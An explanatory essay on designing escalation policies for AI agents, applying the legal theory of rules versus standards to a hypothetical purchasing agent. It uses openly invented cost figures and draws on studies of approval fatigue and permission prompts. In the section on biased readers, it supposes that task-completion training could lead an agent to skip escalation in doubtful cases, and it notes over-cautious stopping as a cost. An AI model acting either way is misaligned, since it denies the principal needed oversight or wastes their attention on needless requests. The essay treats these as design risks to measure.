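# Rules and Standards in Escalation Policies for AI Agents

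## What rules, standards and escalation policies are

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, sending messages and placing orders. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. An agent escalates when it refers a decision to its principal, or to someone the principal has named, instead of acting. An escalation policy is the set of written instructions that determine when the agent must escalate.

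An escalation policy can tell an agent to "ask before any order above $500," which requires no judgment, or to "ask when the manager would want to be asked," which requires the agent to judge each order. Legal theorists call the first kind of instruction a rule and the second a standard. Economists of law have studied the tradeoffs between them since the 1970s, with drivers, polluters and airline pilots in mind rather than software. The same problem arises with AI agents because a principal, like a legislator, has to write instructions for cases that nobody has seen yet.

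### When an agent stops to ask

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as an interruption in which the system suspends the agent's work, registers the pending decision with a higher authority, notifies that authority and resumes the work only when the authority responds. The authority may be a person, an agent with wider permissions or an external approval process. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a proposal for governing agents, specifies that the message should contain the action the agent intended, the rule or rules that triggered the escalation, and the agent's reasoning about whether the action was permissible.

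Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent places 1,000 orders a week. The numbers here are invented. A purchasing manager who reviewed every order would stop 20 of them, such as duplicates, orders for the wrong parts, or orders to a supplier the company is about to drop. Nothing identifies these 20 before review. Each bad order that goes through costs the company $1,000, and each review costs $10 of the manager's time.

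The manager could tell the agent to ask about everything, but the reviews would cost $10,000 a week, and the right answer would be yes 980 times out of 1,000. People who face such a stream of requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, a plainly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a manager responsible for the company's money might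 do better. At the testers' overall refusal rate, though, a manager who reviewed every order would catch fewer than three of the 20 bad ones.

The manager also can't take a long run of approvals as a sign that the agent has earned more freedom. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so their approvals may have reflected habit or fatigue. In Anthropic's data, the same users rejected 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that the kind of question also matters.

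The opposite policy is never to ask. In the example it costs $20,000 a week, because all 20 bad orders go through. Many users of coding agents still choose something close to it, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval and accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the user saw a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval does harm.

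*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the same dilemma and proposes sorting actions before anyone sees them. The system blocks some, lets low-risk ones through, and sends the rest to a person. The result then depends on how well the policy sorts. A policy that escalated exactly the 20 bad orders would cost the company $200 a week in reviews. No wording will achieve that, but an imperfect policy could still cost much less than either extreme.

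### When a command gets its content

A speed limit of 65 miles per hour, the example in Korobkin's *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000), is a rule because the car's speed alone settles whether the driver has broken it. A law that told drivers to go no faster than is reasonable would be a standard, because somebody would have to weigh the rain, the traffic and the state of the brakes to decide what it requires.

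*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) distinguishes rules from standards by when a command gets its content. A legislature sets a speed limit of 65 before anyone drives, while a court decides what speed was "reasonable" after the drive, if the case ever reaches one. In Kaplow's own example, a rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids the release of hazardous substances and leaves a court to decide later which substances those are. For an escalation policy, then, a rule is a command whose author fixes its content before anyone acts, and a standard is a command whose content somebody decides by judgment in the particular case.

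Rules and standards differ by degree, and wording alone does not decide which one a provision is. Kaplow points out that a vague prohibition on dangerous substances works almost as a rule if everybody knows that courts will follow a recent government study of them. In an agent's policy, a term that looks like a rule can likewise work as a standard. *Think Before You Act* requires escalation when a rule prohibits the action outright, when the action is irreversible, and when the agent is genuinely uncertain whether the action is permissible. "Genuinely uncertain" is a standard. "Irreversible" looks like a rule, but it is unclear whether it covers an order that the supplier will take back for a 15% fee. Unless the policy lists which actions count, the agent has to judge, and by Kaplow's test the word works as a standard.

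Rules and standards can each be simple or complex. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) compares three ways of deciding when a commercial pilot must stop flying. The first grounds every pilot at age 60. The second grounds any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third uses tables that combine age, experience, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. The age limit and the tables are both rules because their author decides everything in advance, even though the age limit fits in a sentence and the tables would fill pages. Standards also vary in complexity, as four wordings for the purchasing agent show.

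| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Ask before any order above $500. | Ask before any order above the limit that the attached table gives for its supplier, product type and month. |
| Standard | Ask when the manager would want to be asked. | Ask when the manager would want to be asked, considering the price of past orders, the supplier's record, the remaining budget and the ease of cancelling. |

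Kaplow argues that a standard is not necessarily more finely tuned than a rule, even though it allows every circumstance to count, because nobody has unlimited time to consider them all. A tax code, for example, draws far more distinctions than a jury would if asked what a taxpayer ought to pay. Similarly, an agent under the simple standard in the table might look only at the price. The longer version helps less than one would hope because, as Diver observed, a list of factors adds little clarity when its author leaves open what the factors mean and how much each one weighs.

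### Errors and costs

A command is over-inclusive when it covers cases its purpose does not require, and under-inclusive when it leaves out cases its purpose does require. The age-60 limit is both, because it grounds healthy, experienced pilots of 61 and may let a dangerous pilot of 55 keep flying. For an AI agent, over-inclusiveness produces needless escalations, as when the $500 rule makes the agent ask every month about the same $2,000 order of printer paper. Under-inclusiveness produces missed escalations, as when the agent lets a $90 duplicate order through without asking.

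Rules do misfire in this way in practice. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) summarises Michael and Roesner's analysis of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. Standards cause errors too. Diver argued that a vague command invites misreading even when it matches its purpose perfectly on paper, so a drafter who moves from a standard to a rule may be exchanging errors of application for errors of specification. The standard "Ask when the manager would want to be asked" contains no mistake, but an agent can still apply it badly and make needless escalations or miss necessary ones.

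Besides errors, a command has operating costs, which arise at different times. The promulgation cost is the cost of working out and writing the command before anyone uses it. Diver divided this into the cost of gathering information about the command's likely effects and of getting agreement among the people who have a say. To settle on $500, the manager has to study past orders, and the finance department may prefer $200. Almost everyone can agree at once to "ask when the manager would want to be asked", because the wording leaves the disagreement for later.

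The application cost is the effort of working out what the command requires each time it applies. Comparing an order's price with $500 takes almost no effort, but judging what the manager would want may require the agent to look up the supplier, the budget and the last six orders for the same part. The adjudication cost is the effort of deciding afterwards whether the agent followed the command. An auditor can check a $500 rule with one search of the order records, but checking the standard requires someone who knows what the manager would want to reconstruct each case.

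Kaplow argues in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules generally take more resources to create, while standards take more to interpret and adjudicate. Because either one is created once but interpreted and adjudicated repeatedly, which takes fewer resources overall depends largely on how often the same kind of case comes up.

### From law to AI alignment

The economic treatment of these questions began with Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*. Diver loosely adopted their classification of costs and applied it to the agencies that write most regulations. He added the idea that a drafter trades off a command's clarity, ease of use and fit with its purpose. Kaplow's 1992 article distinguished when a command's content is decided from how detailed the command is, which earlier writers had tended to conflate. Most later discussion starts from that distinction,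 as do the definitions above.

Nay brought the distinction into AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. In *Law Informs Code* (2023, first circulated in 2022), Nay argues that nobody can write "if-then" rules in advance for every situation an AI system will meet, just as the parties to a contract can't foresee every turn in their relationship, but that legal standards can still communicate a purpose. Nay's *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) applies the idea to agents. A driver who obeys a 60-mile-per-hour limit may fail to get a dying passenger to hospital in time, whereas a driver told to drive reasonably can speed up. An investment agent told to act as a fiduciary, someone legally bound to serve another's interests, can draw on the many court decisions about what fiduciaries may do.

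Nay also claims that AI reverses the usual pattern for standards, which take people little effort to write and a lot to apply. Nay argues that a standard takes a lot of effort to instil in an AI system through training but little to apply afterwards, because the system can extend it to cases that nobody listed. As early evidence, Nay tested language models on questions drawn from court opinions about fiduciary duty. OpenAI's newest model at the time answered 78% correctly, compared with 27% for a model from 2020.

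The field has since grown. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, divide it into three lines of research: making AI systems comply with the content of law, adapting legal methods of interpretation to guide their reasoning, and using legal structures to address problems of trust and cooperation. This literature is mostly about what an AI system should do and how it should read its instructions. The question of when the system should stop and ask is narrower, and the economics of rules and standards needs some adjustment to apply to it.

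### An escalation standard is applied before the act

In Kaplow's model, one person acts and another gives the standard its content. A driver guesses what a court would call reasonable, and drives carefully because the court will decide if there is an accident. Under an escalation standard, the agent itself decides, before placing an order, whether the manager would want to be asked. If it concludes that the manager would not, it places the order before anyone else has interpreted the standard, and the manager can only check later whether the agent's reading was right. This is an inference from Kaplow and Diver, who did not consider this setting.

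Kaplow notes that the difference between fixing the law's content before conduct and fixing it afterwards may disappear when officials rule on future conduct, as in granting a licence, because the decision then comes before the conduct. An order that the agent escalates resembles a licence application, because the manager approves or rejects it before anything happens. Orders that the agent does not escalate get no such advance decision. The agent applies the escalation standard alone, so its ability to judge when it needs review matters a great deal.

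Needless escalations are also easier to notice than missed ones. The manager sees a needless escalation at once, because it arrives as a question with an obvious answer. A missed escalation looks like the hundreds of orders the agent rightly let through, until somebody reviews it or the loss turns up in the accounts. A manager who adjusts the policy only in response to visible errors will therefore tend to loosen it, so that the agent escalates less often.

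Nay argues that a standard learned by an AI system needs no adjudication to settle its meaning, because the system has learned that meaning from past decisions. Courts have left a large record of decisions on fiduciary duty. There is no such record of one purchasing manager's wishes at the start, so somebody has to bear the adjudication cost of comparing the agent's decisions with the manager's own.

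Diver's distinction between commands to the public and instructions to an agency's own staff suggests when an AI agent needs detailed written guidance. Diver thought that agencies could give vague instructions to staff, who share a training and work under close supervision. Inspectors were the exception, because most of them work at remote locations where a supervisor cannot watch them, so they need detailed written guidance. An escalation policy resembles an internal instruction, but a purchasing agent that places 1,000 orders a week, of which its manager sees a small fraction, is in much the same position as an inspector.

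## Working out which form costs less

Detailed guidance of the kind Diver recommended for inspectors is worth writing only if people will use it often enough to repay the cost. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow explained when they will.

### Why frequency matters

In Kaplow's example of hazardous substances, an agency writing a rule studies a chemical once, but under a standard, one court after another may have to study it. Under the standard, every factory that uses the chemical must also guess what a court would decide, or pay a lawyer for advice. If thousands of factories use it, the agency's study replaces much repeated work, but if one factory uses it once in 20 years, the agency has paid for research that hardly anybody needed. By this argument, lawmakers should write rules for common conduct and standards for rare conduct.

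Korobkin points out that frequency favors a rule only when the cases resemble one another. A thousand disputes that each depend on different facts would need many different rules, while a single standard might cover them all. A rule also loses its advantage if the right answer keeps changing. Korobkin's example is a safety device that is too expensive to justify one year and cheap enough the next. Lawmakers would have to rewrite a rule that excused manufacturers from fitting the device, but they could keep a standard requiring every cost-justified precaution.

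### What people know about the law

Whether a law is a rule or a standard can also change how people behave, depending on what they learn about it before they act. In *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, Eric Posner summarises Kaplow's model as three cases.

If nobody looks up the law, people behave the same way under a rule as under a standard, because they don't know what either one requires. The legislature then only has to compare the cost of writing the rule with the cost of deciding one case under the standard, multiplied by the number of accidents it expects. If accidents are few and courts work efficiently, the standard is cheaper.

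Suppose instead that everybody takes legal advice under either form. Advice about a standard costs more than advice about a rule, because the lawyer has to study past cases and predict what a court would decide instead of just looking up the rule. The legislature must count this extra cost against the standard, so its choice depends on how many people act as well as how many end up in court.

People may also take advice about a rule but not about a standard, because advice about a rule is more likely to save them more than it costs. The form of the law then changes conduct, since people who know the rule take the precautions it calls for, while people under the standard act on a guess. The better precautions count in the rule's favour, on top of any saving in legal costs. Most real populations mix all three kinds of people, so the legislature would need to know how many there are of each.

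The three cases seem to carry over to AI agents with some adjustment, though this is an inference from Kaplow's model. An agent knows neither form if it never receives the policy, as when another agent hands it part of a task and leaves out the escalation policy. Better wording can't help in that case. A newly installed purchasing agent usually knows only the rule. It can understand "ask before any order above $500" from the sentence alone, but "ask when the manager would want to be asked" doesn't tell it what this manager wants. Once it can search the manager's past approvals and refusals, it can learn about the standard too, but it has to search for each order.

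Cases also have to be counted differently for agents. Courts hear about only a tiny fraction of all drives, so a standard for careful driving can take little work to administer even though driving is common. A purchasing agent has to apply its escalation policy to every order, because deciding not to ask is also a decision. The relevant frequency is therefore the total number of orders, including those where nothing goes wrong.

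### The break-even point

A rule that costs more to write than a standard, and less to use, becomes the cheaper form after a certain number of decisions:

number of decisions = extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving per decision

The saving per decision has to include the cost of mistakes as well as the cost of reading and checking. Otherwise a rule that is easy to apply but usually wrong would seem to cost less than it does.

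The table compares five policies for the purchasing agent's 1,000 weekly orders, with the same $1,000 loss per bad order and the same $10 cost per review, which covers six minutes of the manager's time. It assumes the manager catches every bad order they review. The new figures are also invented.

| Policy | Cost of writing | Reviews per week | Bad orders missed per week | Reasoning and later checks per week | Total per week | Cost per order |
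|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | None | 0 | 20 ($20,000) | None | $20,000 | $20.00 |
| Always ask | None | 1,000 ($10,000) | 0 | None | $10,000 | $10.00 |
| Ask above $500 | Small | 150 ($1,500) | 8 ($8,000) | Negligible | $9,500 | $9.50 |
| Standard | $2,000 | 60 ($600) | 4 ($4,000) | $2,500 | $7,100 | $7.10 |
| Detailed rule | $30,000 | 80 ($800) | 3 ($3,000) | Negligible | $3,800 | $3.80 |

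The $500 threshold barely improves on asking about everything, because many bad orders are small. The standard does better even though it costs $2,500 a week to run. Of that, $500 pays for the model to look up the supplier, the budget and recent purchases and reason about them, at 50 cents an order. The other $2,000 pays the manager to read 200 of the orders that the agent let through. Without that check, the manager couldn't tell whether the agent reads the standard as intended. Even if the $500 threshold had cost nothing to write, the standard would recover its $2,000 drafting cost after about 830 orders, which is less than a week.

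The detailed rule sets a separate limit for each combination of supplier, product type and month. *The Reasonableness Machine* (Sheppard, 2021) explains why such rules take so much work to write. Sheppard imagines a legislator who wants to stop people slipping on snowy pavements and drafts a rule that owners must clear them after a snowfall or pay $400. The draft is too harsh on owners when the snow stops at two in the morning, and it leaves open whether a thin layer of ice counts as snow. To fix it, the legislator has to learn about storms and shovelling, find wording that people will understand and obey, and check for conflicts with other laws, such as noise ordinances that forbid clearing snow at night. Sheppard calls these three costs background knowledge, reliability and compatibility. A legislator who requires only that pavements be in "reasonable condition" leaves most of this work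 to the courts, which have to consider only the cases that reach them.

At $100 an hour, the $30,000 pays for 300 hours of work: 180 to study past orders, 80 to draft and test the limits, and 40 to reconcile them with the company's other purchasing and finance rules. The standard takes only 20 hours to write and discuss.

After that, the detailed rule saves $3.30 per order. Dropping the reasoning and the later checks saves $2.50, and catching one more bad order a week saves $1.00, but 20 extra reviews add 20 cents in costs. The detailed rule costs $28,000 more to write, so it breaks even after about 8,500 orders, which this agent reaches in nine weeks.

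The same calculation gives a very different result for a rare kind of purchase. Suppose the company hires contractors for emergency repairs 50 times a year, and a detailed rule for these jobs would cost the same to write and save the same amount on each. The rule would save $165 a year, so it would take about 170 years to pay for itself. A manager who wanted the money back within two years could spend no more than $330 extra on writing it.

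The result depends heavily on how many bad orders the detailed rule misses. If it missed five a week instead of three, it would cost $5.80 an order and take about 22 weeks to become cheaper overall than the standard. If it missed seven, it would cost more per order than the standard and never become cheaper overall. One missed order costs as much as 100 needless reviews, so an accurate count of misses helps a manager compare two drafts more than a precise estimate of drafting hours does.

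### Where the numbers come from

Posner doubts that anyone can do this kind of calculation properly. To choose between a rule and a standard, a legislature has to estimate what the rule would cost to write, what the standard would cost to enforce, how often accidents would happen if people knew the law and if they didn't, and several other quantities. Good estimates also cost money, and deciding how much to spend on them requires another estimate, and so on without end. If the legislature held hearings thorough enough to supply every number, it would already know what the rule should be and could enact it. Posner adds that courts and legislatures mostly imitate earlier law rather than behaving as the model implies.

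A purchasing manager faces the same problem. To find out exactly how many bad orders a detailed rule would miss, the manager has to study the order history, which is most of the work of writing the rule. But Posner accepts that a model can be useful if it draws attention to the right quantities. For many choices, a rough guess at those quantities is enough. In the example, a rule for emergency repairs would take 17 years to pay off even if the extra drafting cost a tenth of the estimate, and a rule for the common orders would pay off in 85 weeks even if the drafting cost ten times the estimate. A careful study is worth doing mainly for decisions that come up a few hundred or a few thousand times a year, where a modest error could change the answer.

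Korobkin reaches a similar view for a different reason. Economic analysis can list the factors that matter in choosing a legal form but gives them no fixed weights, so Korobkin concludes that the choice is better suited to a standard than to a rule. On this view, the break-even formula is one consideration among several.

### When the actor is a model

There is good reason to keep a rule for people short, because everyone subject to it must learn it. An AI agent can cheaply read a long table of limits before every order, so length is a weaker objection to a detailed rule. Nay claims that AI reverses the usual pattern of costs because a model can apply a standard for the price of the computing. Nay adds that developers can later update the model by training it on newer applications of the standard.

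Cheaper reasoning changes the example less than Nay's argument might suggest. If the cost of the model's reasoning fell from $500 a week to $50, the standard would cost $6.65 an order, and the detailed rule would become the cheaper form after about 9,800 orders instead of 8,500. Most of the standard's cost comes from missed orders and the manager's time. The manager's reviews and later checks take $2,600 worth of time a week, about five times the current cost of the model's reasoning.

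Models can also make rules cheaper to write. If a model drafted the limits from the order history, and the detailed rule cost $5,000 instead of $30,000, the rule would become cheaper than the standard after about 900 orders. That is less than a week of common purchases but 18 years of emergency repairs. So cheaper computing could favour either form, depending on whether a company uses it to apply a standard or to write a rule.

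Each review still takes up a manager's attention. Brennan-Marquez and Maher (2025) argue in *Micro-Costs* that modern life is full of tiny demands on people's attention, which add up and lead to worse decisions. The $10 price of a review covers only the manager's six minutes, not the effect of the interruption on the manager's other work or on the care that the next request gets.

That effect can outweigh everything else in the table. When the agent asks about every order, each review costs $10 and, if the manager is fully alert, has a 2% chance of preventing a $1,000 loss, which makes it worth $20. If the manager catches fewer than half of the bad orders, asking about everything costs more than never asking. If the manager matched the 13.6% refusal rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, always asking would cost about $27 an order, because the company would pay for 1,000 reviews a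 week and lose more than $17,000 to bad orders.

A selective policy can still be worthwhile when the manager is much less attentive. Under the standard, 16 of the 60 orders that reach the manager are bad, so a review by an attentive manager is worth about $267 on average. The reviews would pay for themselves even if the manager caught only one in 26 of the bad orders.

### Whether prediction will make the choice unnecessary

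Some legal scholars expect technology to end the choice between rules and standards. Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict a new form of law, the micro-directive, which would have the benefits of both without the costs of either. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into what Casey and Niblett call "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios." Eliot (2020), in *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives*, quotes their example of a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour, set for a driver with 12 years of experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. The driver has a definite number to obey, as under a rule, and the number depends on the circumstances, as it would under a standard.

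McGinnis, in Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, expects the same trend to favour standards. The main weakness of a standard is that people can't be sure how a court will apply it. As computers get better at searching past decisions and predicting new ones, that uncertainty shrinks, and lawmakers have less reason to avoid standards. McGinnis and Wasick also describe "dynamic rules", which Eliot discusses. These change automatically with the data they are tied to, as American tax brackets have followed inflation under a 1981 statute. A purchasing policy could set its limit at twice the average price of the last 12 orders for the same part, so that nobody would have to rewrite the limit each time prices moved.

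A micro-directive for the purchasing agent would come from a program that estimated the chance that each order was bad. Since a review costs $10 and a bad order costs $1,000, the program would direct the agent to ask the manager whenever that chance exceeded 1%. A perfect program would send the manager exactly the 20 bad orders, at a cost of $200 a week.

Frequency also matters for a program that learns from the company's own records, because it needs bad orders to learn from. If 2% of the emergency repairs go wrong, the company will see about one bad case a year, and collecting a useful sample would take decades. A language model can draw on what it has learned elsewhere about suppliers and fraud, but it is then judging what this manager would want, which is how an agent already applies a standard.

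Somebody also has to decide what the program should aim at. Casey and Niblett accept that people will go on setting the law's broad objectives. Sheppard uses the test of negligence in American law to show how much work this can leave them. The test asks whether someone acted as a reasonably prudent person would, and lawyers disagree about what that means. It could refer to what people do on average, or to whether a precaution cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Other readings appeal to social convention or to morality. Sheppard expects people who want to automate the test to prefer whichever reading is easiest to compute, even if few lawyers accept it.

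The 1% threshold is a choice of this kind. It treats "ask when the manager would want to be asked" as a comparison of costs, and counts every bad order as a $1,000 loss, whatever was wrong with it. A manager might also want to hear about a cheap, sound order from a supplier that is suing the company. For the program to catch such orders, somebody has to think of them in advance, which is also why detailed rules take a lot of work to write.

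Endicott and Yeung (2021) object on political grounds, arguing in *The Death of Law?* that micro-directives would replace law with technological management. In their view, general rules let people take responsibility for their own lives and require officials to give reasons for what they do. A state that issued whatever command a program produced could not give such reasons. Much of this concerns how a state treats its citizens and doesn't apply to a company instructing its software, but the point about reasons does. A purchasing manager explaining to an auditor why a bad order went through can point to a written limit more easily than to a predicted probability of 0.8%.

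The technical objections have held up less well. Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, predicted that most efforts to rewrite legal rules as computer code would fail, as earlier attempts to replace every standard with a rule had failed. In 2021, Sheppard cited estimates that machines would need about 30 years to close much of the gap with people in handling meaning, and another 30 to do the same with context. Language models now work directly with ordinary wording, so nobody has to translate a standard into code before a machine can apply it. The objections about scarce data and unstated aims depend less on the state of the technology.

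Prediction may well give the best escalation policy for common orders, where the company has plenty of records and can put a price on its losses. Even there, the company has to consider which form costs less, because it pays to specify the aim and build the program and must recover that cost over many orders, as it would with a detailed rule.

### Biased readers and biased judges

Kaplow's model, like most economic analysis of law, assumes that people respond rationally to the form a law takes and that any mistakes they make are not systematic. Korobkin objects that psychologists have found systematic errors, and that several of them affect standards more than rules.

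People tend to read ambiguous information in their own favour, a tendency called the self-serving bias. In the experiments that Korobkin describes, people who read the facts of a lawsuit in the role of the plaintiff thought the facts favoured the plaintiff, and people who read the same facts as the defendant thought they favoured the defendant. Similarly, a driver who must keep to a "reasonable" speed is likely to think their own speed is reasonable, while a fixed limit leaves much less room for such readings. The bias therefore works against the caution that economists had expected, in which cautious people would stay well clear of a vague legal line.

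Whether an AI agent has a comparable bias needs testing. Korobkin wrote about people, and a model has no driving habits of its own to justify. But developers train agents to finish tasks, and that training might lead an agent to decide it needn't stop in doubtful cases. An over-cautious agent would stop too often. In the example, two extra misses a week would raise the cost of the standard from $7.10 to $9.10 an order, and the detailed rule would become cheaper after about 5,300 orders. Stopping to ask about each of 200 more harmless orders a week would raise the cost by the same amount.

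The manager who checks the agent's work is prone to a different bias. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Korobkin argues that this hindsight bias leads courts to apply standards too strictly, because conduct that was reasonable at the time looks careless after an accident. By contrast, a court applying a speed limit only has to find out how fast the car was going. A manager who knows that an order for pumps went wrong may show the same bias and decide that the agent obviously should have asked, although nothing in the order would have worried anyone that morning. If the manager then tightens the standard, the agent will ask about many harmless orders like it.

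Training and experience do little to reduce hindsight bias, according to Korobkin, but courts can sometimes keep jurors from learning the outcome before they decide what would have been reasonable. A company can do this more easily. Before revealing the outcome, it can show the manager only what the agent knew when it placed the order and ask whether they would have wanted to be consulted. Korobkin also suggests that the bias does less damage when a standard refers to common practice instead of something open-ended like reasonableness. By that reasoning, "ask about any order unlike those the department usually places" should be easier to judge fairly afterwards than "ask when the risk justifies it".

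## Writing an escalation rule and counting its errors

When a decision comes up often enough to justify a rule, a policy writer can write one in five steps: name the harm, find an observable feature of the action that correlates with it, set a threshold, add exceptions, and test the draft on past decisions. After testing, the writer usually has to return to an earlier step.

### Finding a feature that goes with the harm

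In the purchasing example, the agent needs different information to detect each kind of bad order. A duplicate resembles another recent order, and a wrong part doesn't match the company's list of equipment. The agent can't recognize an order to a supplier the company is about to drop unless the manager keeps a list of suppliers under review where the agent can read it. An author who starts from "risky orders" will probably write a rule based on price and miss these differences.

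Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate model that checks the agent's more consequential actions against written criteria, so that users see fewer prompts. Anthropic grouped the policy's more than 20 default rules by harm: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on untrusted material, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The rules in each group name concrete actions, such as disabling logs or deleting cloud storage in bulk. The grouping helps when somebody asks for an exception and the author has to recall what the rule was for. Some of these rules work partly as standards because a model interprets them, but the author of a strict rule can also start by grouping by harm.

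A feature is useful in an escalation rule only if it is visible before the agent acts. The amount of money is the easiest to check, though it usually indicates the size of a possible loss better than the chance of a mistake. The name of a tool or command can mislead. *python3 setup.py*, an example in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, looks routine, but approving it allows any code the script contains. The destination is often a better guide, because many serious harms involve data or money leaving the organisation. By default, auto mode trusts only the code repository the user is working in. A similar rule for a purchasing agent would escalate purchases from suppliers the company has never paid.

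An escalation rule can also exempt actions that are easy to undo. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without any check, because version control keeps the earlier versions. A purchasing policy could similarly exempt orders that the supplier will cancel for free within 24 hours, as long as the policy states the time limit and somebody looks at the orders before the limit expires.

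Some considerations are hard to write into a rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, who decided on permission requests based on the scope and risk of the action, the environment, and whether the action fitted the task. A rule's author can turn scope and environment into features that the rule checks, for example by listing the live systems. But whether an action fits the task depends on what the user meant, so a rule that looks only at the action can't detect when the policy allows something the user didn't want.

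The feature's value should also come from a record the agent doesn't write. If the agent decides which orders count as "urgent", a rule about urgent orders depends on its judgment as much as a standard would.

### Three tests of a well-made rule

Diver judged rules by three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined and generally accepted meanings among the people who use it. It is accessible if they can apply it to a concrete case without excessive difficulty or effort. It is congruent if it produces the behaviour its author wanted. A rule can have one of these qualities and lack another. For example, a ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel would be transparent but would not improve safety.

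Diver suggested measuring a rule's transparency, accessibility and congruence by putting hypothetical cases to a sample of the people who must follow it. Transparency would be how often they agree with one another, accessibility the time or money they spend on each answer, and congruence how often their answers match those of the rule's author. Diver considered these measures expensive and only proxies for the three qualities. They should cost much less for an AI agent, since a company can run a model on a thousand cases in an afternoon, though that is an inference from a proposal about people.

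"Ask before any order above $500" does well on accessibility, because the agent only has to compare two numbers. It is less transparent than it looks, because the $500 might or might not include tax and delivery, and a subscription at $45 a month could count as $45 or $540. The author can settle both questions by applying the limit to the total price in the first year, including tax and delivery. Congruence is harder to judge from the wording and requires counting the rule's errors.

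### Setting the threshold

The table shows the results of applying several thresholds to one week's 1,000 orders, 20 of which the manager later marked as bad. The figures are again invented, with the same $10 reviews and $1,000 losses. The agreement column gives Diver's measure of congruence, the share of orders on which the policy and the manager agree about whether to ask.

| Policy | Escalations | Bad orders caught | Needless escalations | Missed escalations | Agreement | Cost per week |
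|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 98.0% | $20,000 |
| Ask above $1,000 | 60 | 7 | 53 | 13 | 93.4% | $13,600 |
| Ask above $500 | 150 | 12 | 138 | 8 | 85.4% | $9,500 |
| Ask above $200 | 400 | 16 | 384 | 4 | 61.2% | $8,000 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 0 | 2.0% | $10,000 |

In this example, never asking scores best on the agreement measure but costs the most. The measure treats needless and missed escalations as equal errors, although a missed one costs 100 times as much. The rule's author therefore has to count the two kinds of error separately and assign a cost to each.

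The counts also show how far to lower the threshold. Five of the 90 orders between $500 and $1,000 are bad (5.6%), compared with 1.6% of orders between $200 and $500 and 0.7% of those below $200. Reviews save more than they cost only when more than 1% of orders are bad, so a fully attentive manager should set the limit at about $200.

That conclusion assumes that the manager reads the 400th request as carefully as the first. If the manager catches only 80% of the bad orders when 400 requests arrive each week, the $200 rule stops 12.8 bad orders on average instead of 16. The cost rises to $11,200, with $4,000 for reviews and $7,200 for the bad orders that go through. The $500 rule, under which the manager stays alert, stops 12 bad orders for $9,500. The company would be paying for 250 extra reviews a week to stop less than one more bad order. The $200 rule is cheaper only if the manager catches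 more than about 91% of the bad orders they see.

Over-inclusiveness therefore takes up attention as well as time, and there is evidence of this in medicine. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed the electronic reminders that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received. With each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time, so the number and repetition of reminders seem to have mattered more than long hours or familiarity. Because the study was observational,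 other differences between clinicians may explain part of the result.

Some requests need no reviewer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that permission prompts in Claude Code fell by 84% with a sandbox, which confines the agent's changes to the user's workspace and blocks network access by default. A payment account that can pay only existing suppliers would similarly reduce the purchasing agent's requests for approval.

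### Adding exceptions and second features

A manager who gets 138 needless questions a week will want exceptions to the rule. Diver warned that writing an exception raises the same problems as writing the rule. To let especially robust pilots fly after 60, for example, a regulator has to define robustness. "Reasonably healthy" is vague. A test that requires pilots to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear, but those abilities aren't what make a pilot safe. Detailed medical tables might be accurate, but they are hard to use.

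The break-even share for reviews also applies to exceptions, so an exception saves money if fewer than 1% of the orders it covers are bad. Suppose the agent no longer has to ask about a repeat purchase from the same supplier at roughly the last approved price, and that this covers 60 of the 150 orders above $500. The exception saves $600 a week in reviews. If it lets through one bad order a month, it costs about $230 a week. If it lets through one every week, it costs $1,000 a week, which is more than it saves.

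The exception for repeat purchases from the same supplier at the same price also exempts duplicate orders, which are one of the harms the rule exists to prevent. Requiring at least 25 days since the last order would let the monthly printer paper through and still catch most duplicates.

Adding a second feature can achieve more than moving the threshold. If the agent also had to ask before reordering any part within 14 days, the manager might review 30 more orders a week, three of them bad. With this rule and the $500 rule, the manager would review 180 orders a week and stop 15 bad ones, for a total cost of $6,800. That is cheaper than the $200 rule, with fewer than half as many requests.

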